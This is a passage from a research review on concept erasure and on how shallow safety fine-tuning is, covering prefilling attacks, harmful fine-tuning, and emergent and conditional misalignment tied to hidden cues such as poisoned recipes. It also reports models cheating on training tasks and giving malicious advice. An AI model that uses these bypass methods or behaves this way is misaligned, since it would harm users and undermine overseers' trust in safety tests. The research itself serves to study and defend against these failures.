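Gender accuracy came within 2.4 points of the baseline, but occupation accuracy fell by 14.5 points. Milder settings may be enough to reduce bias in the classifier's behaviour. With 250 dimensions, occupation accuracy was 70.1%, and the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.13, though the gaps shrank by only about a third.

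A projection can only keep or discard whole directions. In the four-point example, it would have to discard x, along with everything else x might be useful for. Saillenfest and Lemberger found a related limit when they removed dialect from representations of tweets. When they kept only 15 dimensions, dialect could still be predicted with 57.2% accuracy (guessing gives 50%), and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. With two earlier methods that use nonlinear maps, dialect accuracy was 53.7% and sentiment accuracy was 73.9%.

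### MANCE

In July 2026, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, proposed a method that edits each representation in many small steps. They assume that the representations of real inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that edits along the surface do less damage to other information. Each round works as follows:

1. Find the representation's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited representations, and work out the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
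2. Use a neural network probe to find the direction in which its prediction of the concept changes fastest. Keep only the part of that direction that lies along the neighbours' directions, and give more weight to those in which the neighbours vary most.
3. Remove some of the representation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

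The method runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds, because removing one signal can make another easier to find. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with two linear steps that take little compute. It applies LEACE and then removes two directions in which the groups' variances differ. The second step can help with data like the four points, where class 0 has variance 1 and class 1 has variance 4.

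Avitan and colleagues erased three concepts from 13 language models: gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether an answer is safe. They measured leakage as a new probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, in percentage points. For each erased concept, they also tracked a related one they wanted to keep, such as occupation when erasing gender, and limited how far accuracy on it could fall. The averages below include only those of the 39 combinations of model and concept in which a method stayed within the limit.

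| | Leakage, 1-point limit | Cases | Leakage, 5-point limit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| MANCE++ without steps restricted to the surface | 5.7 | 20 | 10.0 | 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 38 |

The linear steps left more information about some concepts than others. After both steps, a new nonlinear probe beat the baseline by only 0.3 points for sycophancy, but by 14.8 for gender and 11.5 for safety. The later rounds reduced the gender and safety figures to 1.0 and 0.2. Gender was hard to remove without affecting occupation. When occupation accuracy could fall by at most 1 point, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to the baseline in only 3 of the 13 models. With a 5-point limit, it did so in 12.

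Several details of the evaluation probably make the leakage look smaller than it is. The new probe had 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps, while the one used during erasure had 512 units and trained for 800. The researchers also used the test data to choose the best round of each run, which favours every method that works in rounds. Their tables are inconsistent about whether Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, stayed within the 1-point limit in 13 cases or in all 39, so it is unclear how far MANCE++ is ahead of it.

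Avitan and colleagues note that their figures come from a fixed kind of probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. Fitting MANCE took about eight minutes on one large GPU, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. MANCE also searches the original representations when it processes new inputs, so a developer has to store those representations with the concept intact.

### An autoencoder that receives the concept separately

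In October 2026, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proposed training a pair of networks. An encoder turns the representation x into a shorter code z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. The loss is

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

averaged over the training data. The second term is an estimate of how strongly z depends on the concept. In theory, with a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two are completely independent. Since the decoder receives the concept separately, the code has no need to contain it, but must contain whatever else is necessary to rebuild x.

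This works perfectly for the four points. The encoder outputs the sign of x, which is equally likely to be plus or minus in each class, so no probe of any kind can predict the class from it better than chance. The decoder multiplies the sign by 1 for class 0 and by 2 for class 1, which rebuilds x exactly.

The paper proves a general version of this. If z is a function of x and is independent of the concept, then

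I(x; z) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c)

where I is the information that z carries about x, and H is the uncertainty about x that remains when the quantities after the bar are known. The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is zero if the decoder rebuilds x exactly, so z then carries as much information about x as any concept-free code can. The guarantee requires exact reconstruction and exact independence over the whole population, and training need not achieve either. It also assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept, which is not true of gender in the biographies.

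In a simulation of what may happen when this last assumption fails, researchers made one of three useful features depend increasingly on the concept. The concept could still be predicted from the code only at chance level, and the other two features survived almost intact, but the code kept less of the third as its dependence on the concept grew.

The researchers then tested three kinds of probe on codes made from BERT representations. The first column of the table covers gender in the Bias in Bios biographies, and the other two cover dialect in two sets of tweets, each used for a different task.

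| Probe | Gender, biographies | Dialect, mention task | Dialect, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the biographies, all three probes came within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the baseline. Probes of the same kinds predicted occupation with 73% to 75% accuracy from the codes, compared with about 80% from the original representation. This is a much better trade-off than LEOPARD's, although the two papers used different probes and data splits. The paper does not compare its method with MANCE.

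On the mention task, the nearest-neighbour probe found 4.4 points more leakage than the neural network, so testing with the network alone would have missed most of the leakage. Even a small leak can matter when someone has many texts by the same person. If a probe is right 57.3% of the time for either dialect and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets is right about 93% of the time. Errors on one person's tweets are probably not independent, so the real figure would be lower.

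The researchers also tested directly for dependence between the codes and dialect. They detected none in 20 samples of 1,000 tweets each. With 5,000 tweets per sample, they detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples for the mention task and 10 of 20 for the sentiment task, when chance alone would produce about one in 20. The method therefore greatly weakened the dependence but did not achieve the independence the theorem requires. The paper also reports the best of five training runs, so a typical run may have a slightly worse trade-off.

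Leakage was higher for some other models. With LLaMA representations of the biographies, gender accuracy was about 63% when occupation accuracy was about 81%. Training on the BERT biographies took about nine minutes, while a long run of Obliviator took about 25 minutes on the same hardware.

The code has a different format from the original representation, so the model's later layers can't use it directly. The decoder can convert it back if given a value for the concept. The researchers converted codes from Llama-2-7B this way, supplying the opposite gender each time. A new probe still predicted the original gender from the converted vectors with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1% before conversion.

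Recovery also depends on whether someone knows how the developer edited the vectors. The paper's experiment on toxic language tested an older method that edits vectors with a reversible linear map and a shift. A new probe predicted toxicity from the edited vectors with 71.3% accuracy. Applying the inverse map raised accuracy to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited vectors. Probing only the edited vectors would have made the erasure look far more thorough than it was.

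### Image generators

Erased concepts can also reappear in diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into an image that fits a text prompt. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish two ways a model may stop drawing a concept in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). The model may steer away from the concept when prompted for it but keep the ability to draw it, or it may become unlikely to produce such images at all.

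With ordinary prompts, all the erasure methods tested appeared to work well. But searching for unusual inputs, supplying part of an image or changing the generation process often brought erased concepts back. Some methods that resisted one kind of test failed another. The most resistant methods also tended to do more damage to the model's images of unrelated things.

Some of these inputs already contain part of the concept, such as an unfinished picture of a dog. A fair test would therefore also give them to a model that had never been trained on the concept.

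## In what sense is safety fine-tuning shallow?

Unlike last-layer retraining and concept erasure, safety fine-tuning can change the whole network. Many researchers still call its effect "shallow", but they use the word in three different ways:

1. Only a few layers or components of the network produce the new behaviour.
2. The training mainly changes how an answer begins.
3. The model keeps the ability to do what it no longer does.

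Safety fine-tuning can be called shallow because it changes few layers, affects only the first words of an answer, or leaves the unwanted ability intact. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A language model's output layer scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and adds a separate constant to each token's score. If a developer lowers the constants for all swear words, the change is confined to the last layer but affects every position in an answer. The model keeps the ability to swear, since restoring the constants brings it back. Training could instead alter many layers but change only the first word of the answer to a harmful request. Damage to a few neurons in one layer could in principle destroy a skill permanently.

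Research on layers suggests that refusal depends on few components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists a finding that 50 attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) mediate safety behaviour in Llama models. It also lists findings from elsewhere that 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect, and that a single neuron was enough to bypass refusals. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes refusal partly to blocks in the middle of the network. If that is right, safety fine-tuning differs from last-layer retraining in where it changes the network.

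### The first few tokens

A model writes an answer y to a request x one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · π(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) ⋯

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined which of these factors safety training changes. They compared aligned chat models with their base models, the versions before fine-tuning, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each position:

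D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to v as the next token. The divergence is zero if the models agree and large if the aligned model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. Suppose the aligned model opens with a refusal 96% of the time and the base model 5% of the time. With only two outcomes, refusal or no refusal, the divergence is 2.7. If the models later give the expected word probabilities of 80% and 78%, the divergence is about 0.001.

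Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer from another model, and computed the divergence between the aligned and base models' predictions at every token of those answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Some of that early divergence may be unrelated to safety, because the chat models had also learned to hold conversations. The low divergence later on is more informative, because it shows that once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next words much as the base model would.

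In another experiment, the researchers supplied the first words of the base models' answers and let the models write the rest. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions gave harmful answers in 0% and 2.1% of cases without an added phrase, so one phrase made the base models about as safe on this test. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who decline to do something do not usually go on to do it. Safety training therefore needs to teach a model little more than to start its answer with a refusal. Over 96% of the chat models' answers to these requests did start with a stock refusal.

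When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%. A few steps of further fine-tuning also undid most of the model's refusals, and changed the first tokens most.

### Why training rewards a refusal opening

A model might never produce the first token of a harmful answer but be certain to produce all the rest if someone supplied that token. The probability that it produces the whole answer on its own is 0 × 1 = 0, so it would get a perfect score on any test based only on its own answers.

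Ordinary safety training also rarely teaches a model to stop after a harmful opening. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, and people do not write examples that begin to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what it would write after one. As with the Dominoes images in which the top digit always matched the label, nothing in the training data conflicts with the easy rule.

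### Training on recoveries

Qi and colleagues tried to supply the missing examples. Each one contains a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to reduce

−log π(r | x, h_≤k)

where h_≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is abrupt, with a refusal breaking into the middle of an instruction, but it teaches the model to stop after a bad start. The researchers used 256 such examples and mixed in harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers, so that it would otherwise change little.

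| Test | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for adversarial text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the refusals, though in several cases less completely than before.

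This comparison doesn't show whether the recoveries helped or whether any extra safety training would have. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* by training the same model on the same safety data, once with ordinary refusals and once with recoveries. When they supplied 25 harmful tokens, the model trained on ordinary refusals still continued harmfully in 75.3% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on recoveries, so the recoveries themselves evidently made the difference.

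### Autoregressive consistency

In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues explained shallow alignment by "autoregressive consistency", the tendency of a language model to continue whatever kind of text it is already in. With the usual loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, the slope with respect to that token's score is −(1 − p). Its size is 0.98 when p is 0.02 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so training corrects unlikely tokens much more strongly. A base model that has just written "I cannot" already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal, so training has little to correct there and mostly changes the opening.

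They turn this into a theorem. Suppose that after position t_c the base model gives each next token of the training answer a probability above 1 − ε. Then the gradient of its predictions at those later positions is smaller than

C √(2ε)

where C limits how fast the scores can change with the weights. If the training steps are small enough in total, the later predictions stay close to the base model's throughout.

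The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound is C, which rules out very little, and the slope is still half its maximum. They therefore call their measurements evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption. The mechanism is plausible, but we can't infer from the theorem how much of the effect in real models this mechanism explains.

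The same tendency suggests that models are also vulnerable after the start of an answer. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it both then gave harmful answers in more than 75% of cases.

As a remedy, the researchers extended recovery training to the whole answer. For each example, they compared 32 insertion points, chose the one after which the model most strongly preferred harmful text to a refusal, and trained the model to refuse from there. The table shows harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further training, for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

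| Further training on | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inserted later, 25 | Inserted later, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recoveries from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recoveries from insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that deeper alignment is "helpful but incomplete". The results support this conclusion for the new method too, which still fails about a fifth of the time on long harmful openings. With short openings on Gemma-2-9b-it, the new method produced 13.8% harmful answers, compared with 7.1% for ordinary recovery training. The new method also made four other known attacks less successful on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but that comparison was with the original chat model, so we can't tell whether training on recoveries from the start would have done as well.

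### Keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

If refusals depend on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens during later fine-tuning should protect the refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the usual gradient for each training token y_t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t [log π_aligned(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t)])

where both probabilities depend on the request and the answer so far, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−z). The weight starts at 1 and falls as the new model π_θ makes the token more likely than the original aligned model did. A larger β_t makes it fall sooner. They set β_t to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 after that, with 0.5 for the first. Once a token has become 2.7 times as likely, its weight is 0.24 under the strong setting and 0.95 under the weak one.

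Even fine-tuning on harmless data made Llama-2-7B-Chat less safe. After it learned to summarise conversations, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the constraint, the share rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored nearly as well (50.1 compared with 51.7). The constraint reduced performance more on a set of maths problems, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

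In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026), Tian, Li and colleagues found that a model that is likely to begin with a refusal can still produce harmful content. After harmful fine-tuning, the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still had an initial refusal probability of at least 0.9 on 32 of their test requests. In 22 of those cases, it began to refuse and then produced harmful content anyway. Their defence, SafeHold, adds two losses to the user's fine-tuning, both computed on eight fixed harmful requests. One is the KL divergence from the original model at the first token, which they call anchoring. The other is the ordinary loss on a complete two-sentence refusal.

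They also tested parts of this defence separately. The figures are averages over five models and three tests with requests for malicious code.

| Protection during harmful fine-tuning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| Anchoring only | 71.9% |
| Anchoring and the first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Complete refusal only | 43.3% |
| Anchoring and the complete refusal | 23.1% |

Training on the later tokens of the refusal clearly mattered. This counts against the idea that a model's first word determines the rest of its response. It does not contradict the result of Qi and colleagues, who protected five positions instead of one and did so on every training example.

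SafeHold did more than preserve the original models' refusals, since those models gave harmful answers in 52.0% of cases. Its success depends on the weight given to the refusal loss. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the rate of harmful answers averaged 34.8% at the default weight, 69.7% at half of it and 59.2% at double. The researchers compared these settings on the same tests as for their main results, so the gain on new tests may be smaller. Both this defence and the constraint on early tokens require the provider to run the fine-tuning, because someone who has the model's weights can leave them out.

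### A shortcut in the wording of the request

Safety training can also teach a model a shortcut based on the wording of a request, much as a bird classifier learns to rely on the background. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined this in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. VLGuard, a common safety dataset for such models, pairs harmful questions with refusals and harmless ones with normal answers. Over 80% of its harmless questions begin with "what", while "share" occurs only in harmful ones.

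The researchers reworded harmful questions to begin with "what" and harmless ones to begin with "share". They compared the original 7-billion-parameter model with a safety fine-tuned version and with one that had undergone unlearning.

| | Original | Safety fine-tuned | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, first wording | 64.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers, one rewording | 74.4% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
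| Harmful answers, three rewordings | 90.3% | 55.0% | 10.2% |
| Harmless questions refused, first wording | 0.4% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Harmless questions refused, one rewording | 0.4% | 91.8% | 7.6% |

With three rewordings, one harmful answer out of three counts as a success, which raises the success rate for any model. The original model's rate rose too, although it had no safety training from which to learn the shortcut. The refusals of harmless questions are better evidence. A single rewording raised the rate of these refusals from 4.5% to 91.8% in the fine-tuned model and had no effect on the original. Hiding the word "share" from the fine-tuned model made refusal less likely again, and hiding "what" made it more likely. If we treat each combination of harmfulness and opening word as a group, accuracy in the worst group is about 8%. An ordinary test with the dataset's usual wording would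 miss this and other behaviour that reappears only in particular contexts.

The unlearning method in the table trains the model's internal vectors for harmful inputs towards a fixed random vector. It doesn't use refusals as labels, so the model is less likely to associate harmful inputs with an opening word. Chen and colleagues describe the method as removing harmful knowledge, but they tested only the model's answers. After unlearning, 94% of its answers to harmful questions were irrelevant text instead of refusals. The results show that the model relies less on the opening word, but not whether the knowledge is gone. On a second dataset, with the original wording, the unlearned model gave harmful answers slightly more often than the fine-tuned one (17.7% compared with 14.3%).

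### Wrappers around old abilities

None of these experiments shows what happens to the abilities behind an answer. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in models small enough for them to examine the internal workings. They compiled a program directly into some of the models, so they knew exactly what those models could do. The others were small language models that learned simple tasks on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

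In the main task, a model first learned mostly to count the letter a in a string, and fine-tuning then trained it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. Models with little training in counting b before fine-tuning learned this shortcut and failed on strings without the pattern. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation such as "add one".

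They looked for the old ability in three ways:

- Pruning: after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a, while performance on the new task fell.
- Probing: a linear probe could usually still read the number of a's from the layers, about as well as in the model before fine-tuning.
- Reverse fine-tuning: models that had practised counting b beforehand relearned to count a perfectly within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely done so within about 3,000. A control model that had started out counting b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

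Pruning is the most direct of these tests because it teaches the model nothing new about the task. When the researchers fine-tuned at a higher learning rate, the probe sometimes could no longer recover the old count, so fine-tuning does not always leave an ability intact.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with small models that write children's stories. They used three methods to fine-tune the models to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. The control had not previously been trained on stories with a twist. The table shows the share of stories with a twist after a given number of retraining steps, at the higher of two learning rates.

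| | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix-and-match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Randomisation gives the fairest comparison because two of the other methods had not fully suppressed twists at the start. The randomisation model started level with the control and moved ahead of it within 30 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Tests for relearning unlearned facts need a control for the same reason. The exact figures are rough, since nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth and each may therefore rest on as few as 16 stories.

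### From small models to large ones

Jain and colleagues call for work on larger models and more realistic settings. *TuCo* (2025) points out that their method requires researchers to analyse each model themselves. It proposes an automatic measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a given response in models with billions of parameters.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer indirect evidence from models of up to 13 billion parameters. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining because the pretraining dataset is much larger than the fine-tuning one. In their theorem, a model learns from a large dataset D_1, a small alignment dataset D_2 and an even smaller third dataset. As the third grows, the model's fit to D_2 worsens |D_1|/|D_2| times as fast as its fit to D_1, up to a constant factor. They compare this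 to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches further. The theorem treats the model as learning from all the data together, but developers align models after pretraining. It also assumes a particular distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation.

They tested the idea in two ways. In one, they saved a model at successive stages of fine-tuning and trained each version on answers from another stage. Going back to an earlier stage gave a lower training loss than going forward in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 compared with 0.2327. The two directions also used different texts, and the earlier answers may have been easier to predict.

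In the other, more convincing test, the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. These results fit the view that old abilities and tendencies survive fine-tuning, but they don't locate a wrapper or show which positions in an answer changed.

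Tian and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which harmful fine-tuning removes refusals. In three models, linear probes on the late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.97. In one test, the same models gave harmful answers to 97% to 98% of the requests. The fine-tuning apparently removed refusals without erasing the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. However, the two sets of requests may also differ in vocabulary, so the probes could be detecting wording rather than harmfulness.

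*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects to the picture of a neutral core under a detachable safety layer, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and so produces a different model rather than masking the old one. This is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but it doesn't conflict with the experiments. The wrappers of Jain and colleagues were also changes to ordinary weights, and pruning could still undo them. There is good evidence that many abilities survive fine-tuning in large models, but it is much less certain that only a handful of neurons separates those abilities from the model's behaviour.

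### Newer models

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so safety training has more text to change. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) measured the KL divergence from the base model along this reasoning. The divergence was low or declined steadily in two existing safety-trained models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, but stayed higher throughout with the paper's own method. *SAVeR²* (2026) also reports a high and sustained divergence on safety data, with little change on general questions. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assesses a conversation before deciding whether to refuse, and the change due to training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. Safety training therefore commonly concentrates its changes in the first few tokens, but it does not have to.

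A model can diverge greatly from its base without being safe, since merely phrasing every sentence differently would also produce divergence at every position. Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers, where a difference from the base model suggests resistance. *DeShortcut-Align* measured it while the models generated text, where it may partly reflect a different style of reasoning. A more direct test is to supply a harmful passage and count how often the model recovers.

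There are also few experiments on newer models. *DeShortcut-Align* used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025, to check that its gains held up across training runs. The other main findings come from older models, even in the newer papers. Qi and colleagues used Llama-2 and Gemma, Chen and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5, and Ji and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024. Lyu and colleagues used Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 in 2026, and Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models from 2023 and 2024. None of these experiments repeats the test with refusal openings, or the pruning of wrappers, on a leading 2026 model.

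## Does further training remove bad behaviour or tie it to certain contexts?

Safety training can leave the later part of an answer almost unchanged if it mainly affects the opening. It can also fail to change behaviour on whole kinds of prompt. If a model misbehaves only when a request resembles its bad training data, tests with ordinary questions won't reveal the problem. Researchers have studied this mainly in models they first made misbehave on purpose.

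### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated settings.

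Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To find the cause, they decomposed the model's internal vectors into many directions and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. The most influential direction is normally active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" direction to the original GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters in pretraining, and that becoming more like a bad character makes the bad training answers more likely but also brings in the character's other habits.

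The effect is still easy to produce. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts.

The misalignment caused by training on insecure code also seemed easy to fix. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model with this problem for 35 more steps, using four examples of secure code in each, and its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on good health advice instead lowered them to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. They inferred that good data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour rather than reversing the original training.

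### Mixing in good data

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (April 2026) tested three common remedies in *Conditional misalignment*, using prompts that resembled the bad data. The first remedy was to dilute the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes with different shares of code, at least three times for each mix. Then they asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. In half of the tests, they added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this prompt.

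| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training GPT-4o on one good conversation for every nine pieces of insecure code was enough to make it look safe on the standard questions. With the coding prompt, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly reduced its misalignment, and some remained even at 5%. On a few individual questions, a smaller share of insecure code produced more misaligned answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the same overall pattern, both with insecure code and with bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

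The difference between code and conversation gave the models an obvious cue for when to behave badly. Dubiński and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, generating recipes in which all the fish and seafood dishes, and only those, contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a set with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues picked out three questions as examples, including these two. GPT-4.1 separated the contexts less cleanly and gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even at 10% poisoned recipes.

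### Why good data can leave the cue in place

Dubiński and colleagues propose that bad training has two effects, a general shift in behaviour and a shift tied to features of the training prompts. A model with two numbers shows how the remedies could act on each. Let the badness of an answer be

u + v·t

where t is 1 for prompts that resemble the bad data and 0 for all others. Training on bad data alone pushes u + v towards 1. If both numbers start at zero and the loss is the squared error, gradient descent raises them equally, to u = v = ½. The model is now half bad everywhere and fully bad when the cue is present.

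Now mix in good examples without the cue. If q is the share of bad data, the loss is

q(u + v − 1)² + (1 − q)u²

For any q between 0 and 1, this loss is lowest at u = 0 and v = 1. The good data removes the general shift, but the model ties the bad behaviour to the cue and stays fully bad when the cue is present. The share of bad data affects how fast training reaches this endpoint, but doesn't change the endpoint.

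If the good examples come afterwards instead, they change only u, because they have t = 0. u falls from ½ to 0, while v stays at ½. Behaviour on ordinary prompts again looks perfect, and bad behaviour with the cue falls by half. In this model, good data reduces the hidden behaviour more when it comes second.

### Good data afterwards

The real models differed in the same direction, but by much more. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. If the code and all 10,000 conversations were mixed together, insecure code would make up 37.5% of the data. Training on mixes with shares on either side of that gave misalignment rates of more than 20%.

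This remedy did much more than hide the behaviour. In the two-number model, good data without the cue cannot change v, so in GPT-4o the good behaviour must have spread to prompts with the cue. The remaining 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers, from 100 answers to each of eight questions in each of three training runs. The evidence that something remains is stronger than those ten answers alone, because Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 conversations, and with a second source of good data.

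In 2025, in a setting closer to commercial practice, MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported that more bad behaviour remained after further training. Their models learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses in production, and became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues' account of that work, safety training on conversations then reduced misalignment to zero on tests that looked like conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. This difference appeared without a planted cue, as the safety training had covered conversations but not agent tasks.

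### Inoculation prompting

The third remedy changes the prompts in the bad data instead of adding good data. In inoculation prompting, developers train the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* gives an example in which all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training example includes the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is removed. The instruction already makes Spanish answers more likely, so training does less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

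The two-number model gives the same result if t now marks the instruction. Suppose the instruction alone produces badness of 0.8, so v starts at 0.8. Training only has to add the missing 0.2, which it splits equally between u and v, so u ends at 0.1 instead of 0.5 and v ends at 0.9. The instruction therefore still produces the full bad behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards the model gave few misaligned answers without a system prompt. It misbehaved when it was again told to be evil, which proves little. More surprisingly, it also misbehaved when given harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not have that effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

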